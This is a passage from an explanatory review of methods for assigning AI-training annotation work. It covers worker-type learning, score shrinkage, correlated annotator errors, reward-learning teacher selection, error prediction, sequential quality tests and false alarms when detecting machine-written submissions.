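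1. The platform gives the newcomer random types of job until it can make a reasonable guess at the worker's type.
2. It chooses jobs that test this guess efficiently, while taking account of what those jobs are worth.
3. Once it is confident, it assigns the jobs that suit the worker best. Throughout, it subtracts a shadow price from the value of any job type in short supply.

How confident a platform needs to be before classifying a worker depends on how much harm a wrong classification would do. In one of the paper's examples, experts do both easy and hard jobs well, and novices do only the easy ones well. There are more easy jobs than novices, so some experts have to do easy jobs. Mistaking an expert for a novice therefore does little harm, provided that enough experts remain for the hard jobs. The opposite mistake does more harm, because the novice will be given hard jobs and do them badly.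 If novices got 90% of easy jobs right and 50% of hard ones, each hard job given to a novice by mistake would mean 0.4 fewer right answers on average.

Learning about workers causes the greatest loss when it requires giving them the wrong job. For example, a skilled designer may need to do some programming before the platform can tell whether they are also a skilled programmer. Johari and colleagues prove that, in such cases, no method can keep the average loss per job below roughly C log N/N for large N, where N is the number of jobs per worker and C depends on the market. They also prove that their method achieves this rate. When N rises from 100 to 1,000, log N rises from 4.6 to 6.9, so each worker needs only about 50% more testing, and the loss per job falls by a factor of nearly seven.

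The model assumes that the platform sees whether each job succeeded, that a worker's type never changes and that workers don't behave strategically. In annotation, a company sees success only on gold tasks and on work that someone reviews, so it learns from a trial task only if it also pays to check the result.

### High scores and luck

Suppose annotators' true accuracies average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and everyone does 20 gold tasks. About 2% of them will get all 20 right. Some of these are very good, but many are ordinary annotators who got lucky. Their true accuracy averages only about 0.85, so a company that expects almost no errors from them will find that about 15% of their answers are wrong.

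This is regression to the mean, and the correction is simple if the true accuracies roughly follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1:

predicted accuracy = 0.80 + (score − 0.80) × n/(n + 63)

where n is the number of gold tasks. The 63 comes from the spread of true accuracies: 0.80 × 0.20/0.05² − 1. The formula gives the same answer as adding 63 imaginary tasks to everyone's record, 80% of them right.

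| Record | Raw score | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

When everyone has done the same number of gold tasks, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice. It can change the ranking when records differ in length, and here it puts the annotator with 180 right out of 200 ahead of the one with 20 out of 20. It also matters when a company decides how much extra to pay for a high scorer, since a raw difference of 25 points between two 20-task records predicts a true difference of only 6 points.

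The size of the correction depends on how much annotators' true accuracy varies. With a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.05, a perfect score on 20 tasks would predict an accuracy of about 0.91. A company can estimate the spread from its own records, but it should do so separately for each kind of work. The correction also assumes that the gold tasks resemble the ordinary ones. If the gold tasks are easier, even a score from thousands of them will overestimate accuracy on ordinary tasks.

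The same problem occurs later in training. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because training favours the responses it scores most highly, including those it overrates. One remedy they describe is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward. Raykar and Yu apply similar caution when they rank annotators by the lower end of an interval.

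### Low scores that never change

Underestimating an annotator's accuracy is harder to correct than overestimating it. Suppose a company requires 15 right answers out of 20 to stay on a project. An annotator with a true accuracy of 0.85 will fall short by chance about 7% of the time. If the company then sends that person no more work, it gets no evidence that the score was too low.

An annotator with a true accuracy of 0.70 passes the same test about 42% of the time. An annotator who passes keeps working, though, and further gold tasks or reviews will gradually lower the score. The company therefore corrects many of its overestimates, but its underestimates persist. Checking only active annotators would make the scores look more accurate than they are, because the check would omit the people the company wrongly excluded.

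A second test helps, because the chance that an annotator at 0.85 fails two separate tests of 20 is about 0.5%. However, someone at 0.70 will pass at least one of the two about 66% of the time, so a second chance works best when the company keeps checking those who pass. The company can also assign a small share of tasks at random. This gives low scorers a chance to raise their scores and gives the company a fair sample to compare with its routed work.

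Both remedies cost money, and the harm from doing nothing depends on how many experts are available. In the example of easy and hard jobs, excluding some experts from the hard ones did little harm because others could do them. The harm is greater where experts are scarce, as Mercor says they are. The calculation also assumes that each annotator's accuracy stays the same. If annotators improve with practice, an old score becomes less accurate even if the original test was perfect.

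### Accurate annotators who make the same mistakes

When three people answer the same item and the majority decides, their individual accuracies don't determine how often the majority is right. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three annotators are each right 85% of the time but always give the same answer, their majority is also right 85% of the time. Picking the three highest scores would choose this group and lose 4.6 percentage points.

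Complete overlap is an extreme case. If the three annotators at 0.85 made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 93.9% of the time, and they would be a better choice than the independent group at 0.80. Suppose they give a common answer on some share of items and answer independently on the rest, with the same accuracy on both. They then do worse than the group at 0.80 only if that share is above about 48%. Moderate overlap therefore reduces the benefit of choosing high scorers but does not necessarily reverse it.

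Routing can increase the overlap between annotators' mistakes. Annotators who score well on the same gold tasks may have had the same training or read the same guidelines, and a score based on agreement favours people who answer alike. A company can check for this overlap by giving annotators some of the same gold tasks. Two people who are each wrong 15% of the time would both be wrong on about 2 tasks in 100 if their mistakes were independent, and on 15 if they always made mistakes on the same tasks. The company can then choose the group whose combined answer is most reliable, although a simple linear program can't solve this kind of problem.

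Shared mistakes also matter when each item gets only one answer, as is increasingly common in expert work. If all the annotators prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, the reward model will learn to score confidence above correctness, and more data from the same people will not help. A slightly less accurate pool with more varied mistakes could then produce a better reward model, depending on how harmful the shared mistake is.

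Some researchers select a varied group of annotators to record a range of views, rather than to make a majority vote more accurate. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a method by van der Meer and colleagues that picks annotators so that their perspectives reflect the range of interpretations in the population. This goal applies to questions without a single correct answer, where the percentages above have no meaning.

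### Learning the size of a preference

A reward model needs to learn which of two responses is better and by how much. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable annotator is not always the best source of information about the size of the gap. An annotator who never errs chooses the better response every time, whether the gap is small or large. If an annotator errs more often when the gap is small, how often they err gives some information about its size.

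Their method uses the β model, in which an annotator with a higher β follows the true difference in value more closely. The learner starts with a range of possible reward functions and a probability for each. For each annotator, it calculates how likely each answer is, how the probabilities would change after that answer, and how much error would remain. It averages the remaining error over the possible answers and asks the annotator with the lowest average. In symbols, it chooses

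β* = the β that minimises E[M(P(w | I), w)]

Here w stands for the numbers that define the reward function, I for the annotator's answer, P(w | I) for the learner's probability distribution over w given that answer, and M for an error measure, such as mean squared error.

Suppose there are two annotators, one careful (β = 5) and one noisy (β = 0.5). In the first case, response A is equally likely to lead by 1 or trail by 1, so the learner doesn't know which response is better. In the second, A is equally likely to lead by 1 or by 3, so the learner knows A is better but not by how much. The expected squared error starts at 1 in both cases.

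| What the learner doesn't know | Error after one answer from β = 5 | Error after one answer from β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 0.027 | 0.940 |
| How much better A is | 0.997 | 0.953 |

The careful annotator's answer almost settles which response is better, but it reveals very little about the size of the lead, because this annotator chooses A 99.3% of the time if the lead is 1 and practically always if it is 3. The noisy annotator chooses A 62% of the time if the lead is 1 and 82% of the time if it is 3. One answer from the noisy annotator still doesn't reveal much about the size of the lead, but it reduces the error about 14 times as much as the careful annotator's answer does.

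Very noisy annotators are not useful either. Under this model, the standard measure of how much information an answer gives about the size of a gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better response. For a given gap, this measure is highest when p is about 92%, so the ideal annotator for measuring that gap picks the worse response about one time in twelve. That annotator has a β of 2.4 for a gap of 1 and a β of 0.8 for a gap of 3.

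*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies a similar idea to choosing both conversations and annotators. It uses D-optimal design, a statistical method that selects the data expected to most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. The paper's model of annotators lets their reliability vary with the context. The paper reports better estimates than methods that optimise only one of the two choices.

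Barnett and colleagues tested their rule in a simulation about restaurants. The learner had to find out how much a user cared about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food by asking 21 simulated annotators, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with different preferences, using 100 randomly chosen comparisons each time. The rule gave more accurate estimates than always asking the annotator with the highest β, choosing one at random, or always choosing one with β = 1. It started with high-β annotators, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, and moved to lower-β annotators as it began to measure how much each feature mattered.

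The simulation gave the learner every annotator's exact β, which no company has. A company can infer only the product of β and the gap from the choices, so if it overestimates β by a factor of two, it will estimate a gap half its true size.

The errors also have to follow the assumed pattern. If the careful annotator above got distracted and guessed on a fifth of all pairs, they would choose A about 89.5% of the time when A's lead is 1 and 90% when it is 3. These errors are frequent but provide almost no information about the size of the lead. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out systematic biases, such as a habit of choosing the longer response.

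These conditions make the result a weak reason to seek out noisy annotators for real preference work. There are also simpler ways to measure how much better one response is than another. In HelpSteer3, careful annotators score the difference, and a company can also ask several careful people to compare close pairs and see how their answers split. The result still shows that the most accurate annotator may not be the one who gives the most informative answer.

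### Deciding when to ask as well as whom

The rule above accounts only for the next answer and assumes that the learner does nothing but ask questions. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader model, the hidden utility bandit. At each step, the system can either act or ask one of several annotators for a comparison, and each annotator has their own β and price. In an ordinary bandit, the player sees the payout after each action, but here the system sees only what it got and has to learn its value from annotators.

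In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a student. Each conference publishes a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the system can ask professors which kind is more relevant.

| | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of each kind of paper | 8 | 5 | 1 | |
| Share at ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| Share at ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
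| Share at AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

ICLR is the best choice here. If application papers scored 6 instead of 8, ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2, and the best choice would change even though the three kinds of paper would still rank in the same order. The system therefore needs a measure of how strong the preference is.

The solution, which the paper calls active teacher selection (ATS), keeps beliefs about the hidden values and the conferences. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of recommendations and questions, then takes the action with the best average result. It can pay for an expensive answer early if doing so will improve enough later recommendations, and it stops asking when answers would no longer change its actions.

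The researchers ran ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. They compared it with a "naive" method that explores at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the values once and then sticks to its choice. Both methods found the best conference about three times as often as fully random behaviour. ATS earned the highest total reward and estimated relevance most accurately. A version of ATS that could decide when to ask, but got a random professor each time, usually failed to find the best conference.

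These comparisons are easy to win because the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random and the second nearly does. The naive method based its estimates on the second professor's answers, so it had almost no information to learn from. The version that drew a professor at random nearly wasted two out of three questions. None of the reported comparisons includes a system that always asks the third professor, which is the rule a company would be most likely to use.

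These numbers also give little support to the idea of learning from noise. The second professor prefers an application paper to a benchmark paper 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1. By the usual normal approximation, telling these two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take more than 100,000 answers.

A second experiment applied ATS to a simulated vaccine trial, with three kinds of COVID-19 test in place of annotators: a symptom survey, an antigen test and a more accurate but more expensive PCR test. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at random without testing anyone earned slightly more on average because it spent nothing on tests, but it could not identify the best vaccine. Testing was therefore worthwhile only if someone would use the result after the trial.

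The current version of the paper also shows how to estimate β. Each annotator judges the same pair many times, and the logarithm of the odds that they choose the better item gives their β up to a common scale. Choosing it 90% of the time gives 2.2 and choosing it 70% of the time gives 0.85, so the first annotator's β is about 2.6 times as high. In 100 simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large next to a true value of 0.01, although Freedman and colleagues call the result accurate. The method also relies on repeated judgments of the same pair, and real annotators would remember having judged it before.

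The planning method works with short lists of possible values, so it would need major changes to handle a reward model with billions of parameters. It also assumes that all annotators share the same underlying values, so a careful dissenter would appear to have a low β, or even a negative one, which the model doesn't allow. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, so that the system would ask some groups too rarely and miss important perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on how the system distributes questions.

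## Studies that predict annotation quality from records and behaviour

Every assignment rule needs a prediction of how well each annotator will do each task. A company can fit a predictive model to some of its past work of known quality and test it on the rest. This test measures how well records and behaviour predict errors, but it can't show that assigning tasks by the predictions would produce better data, because the company knows only how annotators did on the tasks they received.

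A company can route tasks using an annotator's past accuracy, their test scores and the type of task, because it knows these before work starts. It learns the annotator's answer and the time they spent on it only after the task has been routed, but these can help it decide which finished answers to check.

### Predicting errors in search ratings

Peters, Hashemi and Rae, all then at Apple, used records from a large commercial annotation programme in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (2023). Annotators saw a query and one result from a music, video or app search, and rated the result on a five-point scale from "perfect" to "unacceptable". For the query "Master of Puppets", the Metallica song would be perfect and a Taylor Swift song unacceptable. Experts who had helped write the guidelines then audited the ratings, and any rating that broke the guidelines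 counted as an error. The data covered 42,611 audited tasks by 751 annotators in 23 countries.

The model combined several kinds of information.

| Information about | Examples | Available before assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Language, popularity of the query, spelling mistakes | Yes |
| The annotator's record | Error rate over the past 7 to 28 days, time on the programme, qualification test score | Yes |
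| The current session | Number of tasks done so far, time since the start | Yes, if the company assigns tasks one at a time |
| The finished task | Rating given, time taken, length of any comment | No |

The researchers used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of those before it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On tasks held back for testing, the AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both video and apps. A single model trained on all three kinds of search reached 0.70.

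This is moderate accuracy, as the paper acknowledges. The paper reports a precision of 0.56 for music, but this averages the precision for wrong answers with the much higher precision for right ones. Given that about 10% of all answers were wrong, the paper's results imply that the model flags about 64% of the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones at the standard cut-off. Roughly four in five flagged answers would therefore be right.

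Even so, a moderately accurate ranking can make auditing much more efficient. Among the 100 music ratings with the highest predicted risk, an auditor would find errors more than four times as often as in a random sample. To catch 80% of the errors in the music test data, auditors would need to check about 3,000 ratings in order of predicted risk, compared with about 5,000 chosen at random. The paper reports this as a 40% efficiency gain. The figure applies only to music, where the model was most accurate. A company that already audits its weakest annotators more often would probably gain less.

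### From auditing to routing

Peters and colleagues did not test routing, but they point out that a routing model could not use anything recorded after the task begins. In the music model, the rating given and the time taken were the second and third most influential features, behind the annotator's error rate over the past 28 days. The rating, the time taken and comment length together account for a little under a fifth of the total feature influence. The paper mentions encouraging pilot studies of a model without these three features but gives no figures.

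Routing also requires predicting which annotator would do better on a particular task, whereas a company can use any difference in predicted risk to choose which answers to audit. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and every annotator gets 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones wrong. A model that could only tell hard tasks from easy ones would have an AUC of about 0.72, slightly higher than the combined search model. It would help with auditing but be useless for routing, because every annotator would be equally likely to get a given task wrong.

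The search model captures some differences between annotators, since their past error rates and experience were among its strongest features. But country and query type also had a lot of influence in the combined model. The paper doesn't report how well the model ranks different annotators on the same task, which a company would need to know before using it to route work.

The results also provide little evidence that the predictions carry over to new kinds of work. When the researchers trained a model on one kind of search and tested it on another, the AUC was only 0.56 to 0.65. The combined model did about as well as the specialised ones, but it was trained on all three kinds of search, so its performance supports using one model for several familiar tasks, not for an unfamiliar one. The study also doesn't separately test cold-start performance on new annotators. The researchers chose the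 test tasks at random, so the same annotator could appear in both the training and test data.

Auditing by predicted risk can distort the records that the predictions rely on. Suppose an annotator gets 10% of answers wrong. Random audits will find an error rate of about 10%, but audits of only their riskiest answers might find 40%. If the company adds that figure to the annotator's record, the model will predict more errors and the company will audit more of their work. Peters and colleagues warn that targeted audits push up measured error rates, and leave the correction to future research. A simple precaution is to audit a separate random sample and calculate annotators' scores only from that.

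### Predicting the next answer from the last few

An annotator's accuracy can change during a project, and an average over past work is slow to reflect the change. In *A Discriminative Approach to Predicting Assessor Accuracy*, Jung and Lease tried to predict whether a crowd worker's next answer would be right. They used data from a 2011 exercise in which workers judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They kept 54 workers who had each judged at least 20 pages that government experts had also judged. These workers averaged 154 judgements each.

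The simplest method uses the worker's accuracy so far, and predicts that their next answer will be right as long as that accuracy is above 50%. For a worker who has been right 67% of the time, it predicts a right answer every time while their accuracy stays above 50%, so it can't predict which answers will be wrong.

Jung and Lease fitted a separate logistic regression for each worker, using 13 features. These included several measures of the worker's past accuracy, whether the latest answer was right, how long it took, and how often the worker had switched between right and wrong answers. They trained each model on the worker's first 20 answers and used it to predict whether the 21st would be right. They then updated the model after each answer to predict the next.

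The model predicted correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the five simpler methods. Its advantage was largest for workers who were right about half the time, for whom a running average gives almost no information. After uncertain predictions, those between 30% and 70%, were discarded, the model still covered almost half of the answers, whereas the simpler methods lost far more of their coverage. In routing, a company could act on the confident predictions and assign the remaining tasks by another rule.

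All of these features exist before the next task begins, so a router can use them. However, the model can't predict whether the next answer will be right without a record of whether every earlier answer was right. Jung and Lease had an expert label for each judgement, but a company that checks only one answer in ten would have far fewer labels to learn from.

The features also describe the worker's recent answers rather than the page they will judge next, so the model can help decide when to give them a task, but not which task. Two features did record topic changes and topic familiarity, but an automatic selection procedure kept them in only 7 and 5 of the 54 workers' models, respectively, compared with 49 for a long-run estimate of accuracy.

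It is also unclear whether the model's predictions reflect changes in a worker's attention or the order of the pages. If relevant and irrelevant pages arrive in long runs, a worker who marks every page as relevant will be right and wrong in long runs too, so whether the last answer was correct will predict well whether the next one is. Jung and Lease report no test that would separate the two explanations.

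### Speed and fatigue

Many annotation sites record how long each task takes and how many tasks each person has done. *Improving User Behavior Prediction* (Ng, Jaidka and colleagues, 2024) used these records as signs of rushing and fatigue. It reported average gains of 14% on one dataset and 12% on another, but these were not gains in predicting annotation quality.

In the first dataset, the task was to predict whether a player in the strategy game Diplomacy thought a message was deceptive. Crowd workers had labelled four other features of each message, such as whether it discussed a move or tried to build rapport. The researchers trained a classifier for each feature, and a small neural network combined the four outputs into a prediction. In the enriched version, they multiplied the outputs by a number calculated from the annotators' speed, the number of tasks they had done or their agreement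 with one another. They also tried message length.

The 14% gain is measured against the same ensemble without this extra information, and it seems to be a difference in points rather than a relative gain. The paper's measure is macro F1, the average of a model's separate scores on deceptive and non-deceptive messages. For the four older types of neural network, the best enriched version gained between 0.097 and 0.173, or about 0.145 on average. Ensembles built on three newer transformer models gained nothing.

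About 95% of the messages belonged to the same class, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have a macro F1 of 0.487. Several of the ensembles started below this, and much of their improvement only brought them up to it. The best score was 0.553 with information about agreement between annotators, 0.518 with message length, 0.494 with working time, and 0.487 with the number of tasks done.

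Results on the second dataset were similar. The task was to predict whether a Reddit comment received more upvotes than average. The largest gain raised the score from 0.285 to 0.475, but always giving the more common answer would score about 0.449. These results provide little evidence that speed and fatigue help even with the task the researchers chose, and the experiments don't test whether either predicts an annotator's errors.

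In the paper's Diplomacy data, annotators agreed more on messages labelled by people who had done fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.44). Time spent had almost no relationship with agreement (0.04). In a separate task, Ng and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the grammar of short political arguments. "Masters", whom Amazon selects for good past performance, took an average of 378 seconds per task, compared with 1,336 for ordinary workers. Masters who took longer gave ratings further from the average, but time made no difference among ordinary workers.

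A rule about speed may therefore work for one group and fail for another, because experienced annotators can be fast from knowing the work and beginners from not reading it. The average rating is also an imperfect standard, since a slow annotator may have noticed something the others missed.

### Combining annotators with a classifier

Most of the predictors so far needed known answers to learn from. CROWDLAB, a method from the data-quality company Cleanlab, uses the annotators' own answers and a trained classifier instead. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, treat the classifier as one more source of opinion and take a weighted average:

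p = (w_M p_M + Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ) / (w_M + Σⱼ wⱼ)

Here p_M is the classifier's probability for each possible answer, pⱼ is a similar set of probabilities based on annotator j's answer, and the w values are weights. The sums include only the annotators who answered the item. The calculation has five steps.

1. Take a majority vote on every item and train a classifier to predict the result from the item's content. The prediction for each item comes from a version of the classifier that did not train on that item.
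2. Calculate P, the average share of annotators who match the majority on items with more than one answer. An annotator's choice then counts as a prediction with probability P, and the other possible answers share the remainder equally.
3. Give each annotator the weight wⱼ = 1 − (1 − sⱼ)/(1 − b). Here sⱼ is how often they agree with others who answered the same items, and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.
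4. Calculate the classifier's weight in the same way, using its agreement with the majority, and multiply it by the square root of the average number of answers per item.
5. Average the probabilities for each item and choose the answer with the highest result.

Suppose annotators are deciding whether responses are harmful, and P is 0.9. Always giving the most common answer would match the majority 60% of the time, so b is 0.6. Annotator A agrees with others 92% of the time and gets a weight of 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. Annotator B agrees 70% of the time and gets 0.25. The classifier matches the majority 85% of the time, and items have 1.44 answers on average, so its weight is 0.625 × 1.2 = 0.75.

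Now suppose the classifier gives a certain response only a 20% chance of being harmful.

| Who says it is harmful | Combined probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.56 |
| B alone | 0.38 |
| Both A and B | 0.61 |

The classifier overrules B but not A. CROWDLAB should help most on items with one answer, because Dawid–Skene has no other answer to compare it with, while CROWDLAB can use what the classifier learned from similar items. CROWDLAB also needs less data about each annotator, because it estimates only one weight per person instead of a full confusion matrix.

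CROWDLAB then scores each annotator by how often they match the combined answer on items with several annotations, and by the average probability that the ensemble gives to the answers they chose. The second measure lowers an annotator's score less for choosing a plausible alternative on an uncertain item than for choosing an unlikely answer on a clear one. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the second when the classifier is more reliable.

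Goh and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that several people had labelled, and checked the results against known answers. They report that it beat majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD at finding the right label, identifying doubtful labels and ranking annotators. The developers ran these tests themselves, on images that mostly have one correct label.

For preference comparisons, a reward model could replace the classifier, but it would inherit the majority's biases. If the majority favours confident answers, an annotator who prefers a correct but cautious one will disagree with both the other annotators and the model. The formula treats the two disagreements as separate evidence, although the model learned its preference from the majority.

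### Approval ratings

An approval rating is the easiest record to use because the platform has already calculated it. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer and colleagues (2021) compared several services that recruit people for online studies. They tested whether participants paid attention, understood instructions and reported their results honestly. They concluded that approval ratings did not predict data quality, but how much time people spent on a site and why they used it did. The lowest quality came from people on Mechanical Turk who called the site their main source of income but worked there only a few hours a week.

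One explanation is that approval ratings hardly varied. In the first of their two studies, half the participants on each site with such ratings reported 98% or more. The second study admitted only people with at least 95% approval, and the data from Mechanical Turk were still poor. With the same threshold, the data were good from CloudResearch, which recruits from the same workers but blocks those it considers unreliable. However, the original analysis of the second study found a small positive relationship between approval ratings and data quality.

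Prolific, which performed well, had an interest in the result. Gordon (2021), in a post on Prolific's website, says that the company decided to test its participants against those of other platforms. A technical error also affected one of the honesty questions in the second study, but according to the erratum by Peer and colleagues, correcting it did not change the conclusions.

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, found much the same in data from 2024. They recruited three groups through Mechanical Turk: people with no required rating, people with at least 95% approval, and Masters. Everyone answered a questionnaire that included five very easy attention checks, such as whether someone diagnosed with cancer was likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of each of the first two groups answered all five correctly, compared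 with at least 90% of the Masters.

Each real question also appeared twice in the questionnaire, in different words. Masters' two sets of answers had an average correlation of about 0.7, compared with 0.11 for people with no required rating. The 95% threshold made no significant difference. A second experiment with new participants and another questionnaire gave similar results.

The reason may be how researchers award approval. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, even if the data are poor, so careless people and automated accounts can keep a good record. A rating can predict quality only if the people who award it check the work and reject bad submissions.

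The Masters result suggests that a platform can predict quality from its records when it uses better records. Amazon says it selects Masters by statistically monitoring performance across many tasks, but it does not publish its exact criteria. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that selection from other differences between the groups, such as the Masters being about 12 years older on average. Answering a questionnaire carefully is also much easier than judging a medical answer, so the result concerns attention more than expertise.

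A short test can also predict attention. In *Online panels in social science research*, 78% of the survey participants who passed an initial screening test later passed all four attention checks, compared with 45% of those who failed it. The test was useful but far from decisive, since using it to exclude people would have removed many who later passed every check.

### Unusual speeds and answers

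A company often has no known answers for a new project, but it can look for annotators whose behaviour differs from everyone else's, which is called anomaly detection. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared online participants partly on whether they worked slowly enough to read every question and whether each had a unique internet address and location. Failing these checks can indicate rushing or one person using several accounts, though two people in the same household may also share an address.

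The simplest measure of unusually fast or slow work is a z-score, which is the time an annotator spent on a task minus the average time for that kind of task, divided by the standard deviation. If tasks take 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 6, someone who takes 32 minutes has a z-score of 2. micro1, a company that supplies human data for AI training, recommends averaging this score over all of an annotator's tasks. It says people who average above 1.5 are usually perfectionists, doing something else at the same time, or claiming pay for time they didn't work.

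These explanations call for opposite responses. micro1 advises comparing time spent with task quality to identify the perfectionists, then promoting them to check other people's work. Its page gives no data on how often each explanation is correct. An average of 1.5 over 25 tasks is very unlikely to be chance if the times are independent, but the cause can't be determined from the score. The method also assumes that the tasks in a batch take about the same time. Annotators who are given the hardest tasks because they are skilled will look slow unless the company compares them with others doing equally hard work.

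The z-score is also poor at detecting people who rush. Working times usually have a long upper tail, because some people leave a task open while they do something else. Suppose the average is 20 minutes and the standard deviation is 15. Someone who answers in one minute has a z-score of only −1.3, while someone who takes 50 minutes has a z-score of 2. Using the logarithm of the time, or setting a minimum based on how long the material takes to read, would catch rushing more reliably.

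Patterns in an annotator's answers can also help. If the two responses appear in random order, a careful annotator should choose the one on the left about half the time. Over 200 comparisons, the standard error of that share is 3.5 percentage points, so someone who chooses the left response 70% of the time is almost certainly influenced by its position. Unlike checking agreement with the majority, this check doesn't penalise unusual opinions.

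### Testing as answers arrive

A company could use a sequential test on an annotator's gold task answers to decide whether to act. The test updates the evidence after each answer and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, rather than after a fixed number of tasks.

Suppose good annotators get 90% of gold tasks right and poor ones get 70% right. A poor annotator is then three times as likely as a good one to give a wrong answer, so the test adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to a running score for each wrong answer. A good annotator is slightly more likely to give a right answer, so each right answer subtracts about 0.25. If the company accepts about a 5% chance of error either way, it flags the annotator when the score reaches 2.94 and clears them when it falls to −2.94. Starting from zero, an annotator is flagged after three wrong answers in a row or cleared after twelve right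 ones.

By the standard approximation, this test needs an average of about 23 gold tasks to clear a good annotator and 17 to flag a poor one. A test with a fixed number of tasks would need about 39 for the same accuracy. Repeating a fixed test after every answer would not match that accuracy, because each repetition gives a good annotator another chance to fail by bad luck.

A company may also want to detect when an annotator's work suddenly gets worse, perhaps because someone else has started using the account. If an annotator gets 90% of 500 tasks right and then only 60% of the next 20, the overall average falls only to 88.8%. A common version of the sequential test stops the score from falling below zero, so that earlier correct answers can't offset new mistakes. If accuracy fell to 60%, the score would take about 10 gold tasks to rise from zero to the threshold. A company that runs the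 test indefinitely should set a higher threshold, because even a good annotator will eventually make several mistakes close together.

micro1 recommends a similar kind of continuous checking, with hidden benchmark tasks throughout a project, and says that this can reveal account sharing. Hidden tasks will detect a new person who is worse than the original annotator, but not one who is equally good.

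### Language models and false alarms

An annotator can also ask a language model to do the work, which may raise the usual scores while making the data worse. Suppose two of the three people judging each item copy the same model's answer, which is right 80% of the time. Those two will always outvote the third, so the majority will be right only 80% of the time and the benefit of asking three people is lost. An agreement score, or Dawid–Skene, would rate the two copiers as the most reliable annotators.

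Gold tasks with very clear answers won't reliably catch annotators who submit a language model's answers, since the model is likely to get those tasks right too. Automated respondents can also pass common attention checks. But using a language model doesn't always make the work worse. In the Skywork experiment, annotators with access to search engines and language models produced better training data. A company therefore has to distinguish annotators who get help with a judgement from those who let the model make it, and may not be able to do so from the text alone.

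Most detectors of machine-written text either measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to contain fewer surprising words, or use a classifier trained on human and machine writing. If an annotator only clicks on the better response, there is no text to analyse, and a justification of one or two sentences provides little evidence. An error rate measured on long essays may not apply to text this short, or to writing from a newer model.

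Even a detector that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the annotators it flags, because genuine annotators greatly outnumber inauthentic ones, who submit machine-generated work as their own. Suppose 5% of 10,000 annotators are inauthentic, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine annotators. It would flag 450 inauthentic annotators and 475 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
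|---|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

The detector flags 925 people, and 475 of them, just over half, are genuine annotators. If 20% of annotators were inauthentic, about 82% of the flags would be correct. With 5% inauthentic, the company would need to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% for 90% of the flags to be correct.

Repeated checks can make the problem worse. If the company runs the detector every month and the false alarms are independent, about 46% of genuine annotators will be flagged at least once in a year. If a second detector with the same error rates had to confirm each flag, and the two made independent mistakes, false alarms would fall from 475 to about 24, but the number of inauthentic annotators caught would also fall from 450 to 405. In practice, both detectors may mistake the same formal or repetitive writing style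 for a machine's, and the second would then clear far fewer genuine annotators.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. In the search study, flagging a correct rating only led to an unnecessary audit. If a company closes an account because of a mistaken flag, a genuine annotator loses their work. The company also gets no later answers that could reveal the mistake, as when someone fails a screening test by chance.

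## Experiments that compare ways of routing tasks

Accurate predictions do not guarantee better data, so researchers test a routing rule directly by assigning similar tasks by that rule and by another, such as random assignment, and comparing the results. In a live experiment, the rule determines who receives each task. In a replay, researchers first collect several annotators' answers to every item and then work out which of those answers each rule would have requested. A replay costs less and tests every rule on the same answers, but it does not show how a rule would affect annotators, who may tire, turn down tasks or improve with practice.

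### Early tests with crowd workers

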